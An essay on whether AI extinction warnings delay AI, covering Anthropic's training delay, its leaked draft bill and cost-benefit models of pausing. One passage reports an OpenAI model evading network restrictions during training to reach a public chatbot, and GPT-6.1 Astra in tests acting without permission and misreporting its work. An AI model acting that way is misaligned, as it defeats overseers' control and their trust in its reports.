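| | Draft bill leaked on 16 October | Essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | States free to go further in most areas |
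| Blocking a dangerous model | A judge must find an imminent risk | Authorities can block release, training or internal use through a clear procedure |
| Outside testers | Register but need no licence | Government agencies or approved third parties |
| Pacing | Left for later | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and safety standards that rise with ability |

Either Anthropic changed its mind after the criticism, or it publicly asks for more than it expects to get in private. The revised bill will be better evidence than the essay because legislators can vote on the bill.

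The draft fits the barrier claim badly, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would not design rules that are so hard to enforce. It looks much more like regulatory capture through weak rules. The timing supports this reading. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, saw it as an attempt to get Congress to override state laws while Republicans still controlled it, in exchange for transparency with little enforcement.

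Anthropic also had an unusual reason to fear the government. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, who thought the draft "pretty reasonable" though too weak, pointed out that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. I think this is a good defence of the judge's role, but it doesn't explain why evaluators need no licence or why states should lose their power to act.

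### What Anthropic gave up and who can check

| Step | Cost to Anthropic | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | A later next model | Anthropic set both dates, but evaluators could look at its plans |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to build the next | Two weeks' help from its best model | Evaluators, though Anthropic decides which research is exempt |
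| Moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | Slower work on capabilities | Mostly Anthropic |
| Holding back general release of new frontier models | Lost sales | Customers, who can see what is for sale |
| Admitting evaluators | Less secrecy and possible embarrassment | METR |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's sales were running at about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the next model would have raised them by 10%, the delay would cost about $800 million in revenue, 20 times Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. The cost may be lower because smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost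 time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the stock market listing.

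An earlier delay is easier to check. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and customers could see that they didn't have it. Amodei says the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting, but only Anthropic knows how large that lead was.

OpenAI also says that in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Anthropic could make the same complaint about OpenAI, and evaluators inside both companies would help each believe the other.

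### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the second essay came out, adding roughly $85 billion to the company's value. Someone who believes that extinction warnings help sell AI might take this as proof that the warnings benefit the company financially.

The rise proves very little, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day and index funds had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches admits that this makes it impossible to say how much of the rise came from the essay, but still concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost. Even that doesn't follow, because the index funds' buying could have raised the price by 10% while the essay lowered it by 3%, and the result would look the same. Investors had also known about the delay since October, so the price already reflected much of its effect.

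Share prices of other software companies may be better evidence of what investors noticed. Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, which Mynavi News links to Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. If Mynavi is right, investors reacted to a passage about how useful Claude is, not how dangerous AI might become.

### Sincerity and self-interest

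Coxon's unvested shares are the clearest sign of sincerity, but only of Coxon's. The best evidence of Amodei's sincerity is that Anthropic delayed a training run before anyone required it to, and that he has asked for a longer waiting period than his company's own and for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's models. He may expect Congress to refuse, in which case asking would risk little.

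The leaked draft is the best evidence of self-interest, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators rather than the public and it protected the company from regulators. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the listing. A sincere company might still have listed, since it needed money to stay at the frontier and thought its presence there would make the world safer. But the founders also sold some of their shares in the listing.

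Coordination with rivals, limits on Chinese competitors and rules modelled on Anthropic's own practice would all appeal to a company that feared AI, wanted higher profits, or both. AI executives' support for these measures is therefore weak evidence of their motives. In January Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining. Now that it has public shareholders, delaying again would be harder to explain by self-interest than anything it has done so far.

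## Whether warnings have delayed AI, and what a delay costs

A training delay like Anthropic's may make AI safer, but it could also lead to deaths. The claim that fear of extinction holds back useful AI is true only if the warnings have slowed AI and the delayed AI was worth having sooner.

### The delays so far

The best-known attempt to slow AI had no visible effect. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed a March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but no frontier AI company paused. Elon Musk signed it and launched xAI a few months later.

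A six-month pause might not have changed much. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year among people who feared AI. None of them argued for a simple six-month pause, and most thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run.

The United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but does not impose a delay. Companies have imposed the main delays on themselves.

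| What the company delayed | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of the first Claude | About six months | Users waited about two months longer for a chatbot of this kind |
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 | Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI: part of the training of GPT-6 Astra | About two weeks, summer 2026 | No published estimate |
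| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Still on hold in mid-September 2026 | No published estimate |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; planned for October 2026 | Customers waited for a later model |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Two to three days, by one estimate |

A company's delay can be much longer than the public's, because users wait only until another company offers something as good. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it would have appeared around September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT.

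Users probably lost more from the delay of Mythos, because if Anthropic really was several months ahead, nobody else could sell them an equivalent model for much of that time.

OpenAI's delays followed events inside its own laboratory. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on models it planned to release. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's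 *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls its cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

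These pauses are weak evidence that warnings of extinction slow AI. A company that had never heard such a warning might still hesitate to sell a program that lies about its work, or to keep training one that breaks into other companies' systems. The warnings may have made OpenAI more willing to stop, but it had other good reasons to do so.

Permanent precautions could slow research more than a pause does. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory could do about a sixth less of that work. If monitoring added as much to the computing needed for all its research, the laboratory would lose about two months' work a year.

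### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, has used a model to estimate how much Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median estimate of two to three days but thinks this is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose the next model would let researchers work 6% faster. If they go without it for 42 days, they lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. They would lose the full six weeks only if all research stopped.

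The real delay might even be zero. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that if the pause were fake, someone inside the company would probably speak out.

Waiting periods delay AI more. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants from Congress would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers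 every small improvement in a model.

Meanwhile, AI research has sped up. METR found that Anthropic was making about as much progress in three weeks as it had made in six a year earlier.

Warnings have not stopped investment either. Anthropic's public offering alone raised more than three times as much as investors had put into all generative AI in 2023, the year of the open letter and the statement on extinction. According to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), stock markets rose over the year to September mainly because of optimism about AI. On 30 November Anthropic's shares were up 7% in the morning and closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Because index funds were buying the shares, the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the training delay.

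Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings. But the warnings may also have sped AI up, because fear of AI helped create two of the leading AI companies. It led Musk to become an early donor to OpenAI, and Amodei says he founded Anthropic partly to reduce the danger. If either company brought powerful AI forward by even six months, that would outweigh all the postponements Lifland estimates, including the one from a 90-day wait. Nobody knows how quickly others would have built the same technology, so the warnings could have either delayed AI or sped it up overall.

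### Andreessen and Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He is right that delay does harm if AI would have saved those people, but he leaves out the deaths that a delay might prevent. Testing new drugs also delays possible cures, and it is still worthwhile if it keeps enough deadly drugs off the market.

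Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped spread the fear of superintelligence, weighs the risk of building it against the risk of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the patient might also die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

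Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If everyone's risk of dying fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stayed there, they could expect about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

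At a 97% risk of extinction, everyone would have a 3% chance of living about 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately. The average is about the same as living 40 years for certain, but few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom isn't recommending it. His calculation shows only that a very large possible gain can outweigh a very large risk if we care about nothing except the average.

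In a more useful model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts low, Bostrom finds that it is usually best to launch immediately. If it starts higher, the best delay is longer, but usually less than ten years. Waiting is most worthwhile when research makes AI safer slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting usually just means more deaths. But if the risk is very high and research can't reduce it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

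The best length of delay also depends on how people value the future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is longer, because centuries of extra life count for less. The best delay is shorter if life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

A simplification in the timing model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year. But only about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are young or middle-aged. If the model uses the 40-year figure, it overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three.

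Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. A preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that he had planned a second analysis, of how to reduce the risk of extinction, but set it aside, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Olle Häggström, who had mocked Amodei's slowdown as far too small, also objects to Bostrom's arguments for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls such arguments abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

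In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom concludes that the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. By that reasoning, holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is better timed than delaying the start of training. Researchers can learn more about a dangerous model once they have it, but they also have to stop it from escaping and stop thieves from copying it.

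### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, compares the risk of extinction with the income that AI could bring. In the basic model of his paper *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a constant chance δ of killing everyone each year. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. It then turns it off and keeps the income it has reached. The best T maximises

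e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

which is the chance of surviving T years multiplied by the wellbeing, u, that people get from their consumption at the end. Society should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to further income, so they become less willing to risk it.

Suppose AI gives 10% growth a year with a 1% risk of extinction. Society should then stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If it is worth six today, the answer depends on how much people still value extra money as they get richer:

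- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction.
- If every doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, it should stop after four and a half years and accept a chance of about 4%.

Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk becomes much larger if AI also reduces death rates. Extra wealth adds less to people's lives as they get richer, but an extra decade of good health may be worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger for AI that cures diseases than for AI that makes people richer.

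This model is less helpful for judging a six-week delay, because it assumes that nothing can make AI safer. Another of Jones's papers, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), does allow for safety work. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. Safety spending may remove much less risk than that, but Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on it can be justified even without counting future generations.

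### When a delay saves more lives than it costs

About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a fraction f of those deaths, a delay of d days costs about

60 million × (d ÷ 365) × f

lives. For a six-week delay, that is about 6.9 million × f. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.084 percentage points × f.

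| Deaths AI would prevent (f) | Cost of 2.5 days | Cost of six weeks | Cost of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1) | 411,000 lives | 6.9 million lives | 60 million lives |
| A tenth (0.1) | 41,000 lives | 690,000 lives | 6 million lives |
| A hundredth (0.01) | 4,100 lives | 69,000 lives | 600,000 lives |

These are the reductions in the chance of extinction that would make up for those deaths, in percentage points:

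| f | 2.5 days | Six weeks | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.084 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0084 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00084 | 0.0073 |

For comparison, curing every cancer would make f about one sixth. Delaying an AI by six weeks usually delays the cures it discovers by six weeks too, even if they take ten years to reach patients, so that lag is not a reason to use a much smaller f. The exception is when something else is holding a cure up, such as a shortage of hospitals to run clinical trials.

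If Lifland is right about Anthropic's training delay, the 2.5-day column applies to it. Even if AI would prevent every death, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 20,000. Six weeks of work on alignment and on preventing theft of the model could plausibly cut it by that much, though nobody has measured the effect.

The estimate of the danger matters more for longer delays. Even if f is 1, a six-week delay has to remove less than a hundredth of the danger to be worthwhile for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but 84% of it for someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, which is a lot for six weeks. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A ten-year delay would lose 600 million × f lives, and to make up for that it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 7.3 points × f. If f is 1, people who put the danger at 5%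 should reject such a delay on behalf of everyone now alive, while those who put it at 75% might accept it.

Counting lives also gives an 80-year-old who would gain a few years from AI the same weight as a child who would lose a whole lifetime to extinction. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from each person, a delay would need to reduce the risk by only a quarter as much as the table shows. But if AI let everyone live for 1,400 years, a person who died during the delay would lose about as many years as a person who died in an extinction, and the figures in the table would hold.

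### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If that would be 100 billion people, and they count as much as people alive now, a six-week delay has to reduce the chance of extinction by only about 0.0064 points × f, less than a thirteenth of the earlier figure. In an earlier paper, from 2003, Bostrom similarly concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

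Many people reject this reasoning because someone who never exists can't miss being alive. They may still want humanity to continue without equating a person who is never born with one who dies. The disagreement bears on how much risk is acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A 70-year-old billionaire who hopes AI will cure ageing might therefore want to move faster than is good for humanity.

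Concern for future generations can also be a reason to hurry. If war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safe AI would remove them, then a six-week delay adds about 0.012 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The delay helps future people only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than that.

### When a delay buys no safety

If a delay doesn't make AI safer, the people who die during it have lost their lives for nothing. This could easily happen if a company stops training but does nothing useful with the time. Astral Codex Ten describes another problem, called compute overhang. Chips keep getting better during a pause, so when training resumes, models may improve in one sudden jump, which would give researchers less chance to find and correct mistakes than a series of small steps.

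Gan's paper shows how much depends on whether safety research works. In its model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Safety findings reduce the danger from every later AI system. The main scenario takes its figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

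If the company put all its computing into safety research, the monthly danger at any given level of AI ability would halve every 2.9 months. At that rate, a six-week pause at the start, when models are weakest, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%. If every catastrophe killed everyone, that reduction would be over 100 times what the break-even calculation requires, even with f at 1. But if the chance of catastrophe were only 1% and safety research were a tenth as productive, the pause would reduce that chance by only about 0.03 percentage points. That would be too little to break even if AI would prevent every death, but enough if it would prevent a tenth of them.

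Both results assume that all other work stops and all computing goes to safety, so they are of little use for judging Anthropic's delay. The 75% is also a judgement rather than a measurement, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

A delay can also make AI more dangerous by giving a careless rival the lead. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, each percentage point a delay adds to the rival's chance of being first raises the danger by 0.2 points. If a six-week delay raises the rival's chance by one point, it must add about 0.28 points of safety, instead of 0.084, to be worthwhile when f is 1.

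American rivals are the more immediate concern, because they are often only a few months behind. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's rush to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work during the autumn, which makes it less likely that either gave the other the lead. Other companies could still gain on both.

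A short delay is less likely than a long one to let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped improving its models, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This helps with a delay of months, but Lifland accepts that a slowdown of many years would probably need an agreement with China.

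### AI that a frontier delay leaves alone

The break-even calculation covers only deaths that more capable AI would prevent, so f should exclude any that today's tools can already prevent. If Anthropic postpones a training run, a hospital can still use AI to flag anomalies in scans, and a farmer can still ask Claude whether two medicines are safe together.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that even if frontier development stopped now, today's models could support years of innovation and economic growth as companies built more data centres. Much of the benefit in poor countries also depends on electricity, internet access and people to check the answers, and a delay in frontier development would not take these away.

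Even a very long pause could leave existing AI running. A group of researchers has proposed replacing chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run approved ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group say such a pause could last a decade or more while countries continued to benefit from existing models. Any lives that future models would have saved would still be lost, and over ten years that could be a very large number.

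Some safety measures leave current users worse off. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos, a model that already existed. Safety research can also use computing power that would otherwise serve customers. In one of Gan's plans, the company spends a long period on safety research before it resumes development. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of what they would have received over five. A hospital that relied on that company's models would have to find another supplier.

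Policymakers can avoid much of this harm by restricting only the riskiest research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing frontier AI would do more good than harm, but they think any policy should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. If slowing frontier AI becomes necessary, they say, companies should move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to getting existing AI into wider use. If some of those resources went into medical uses of today's models, delaying frontier AI could save lives even without counting any reduction in extinction risk.
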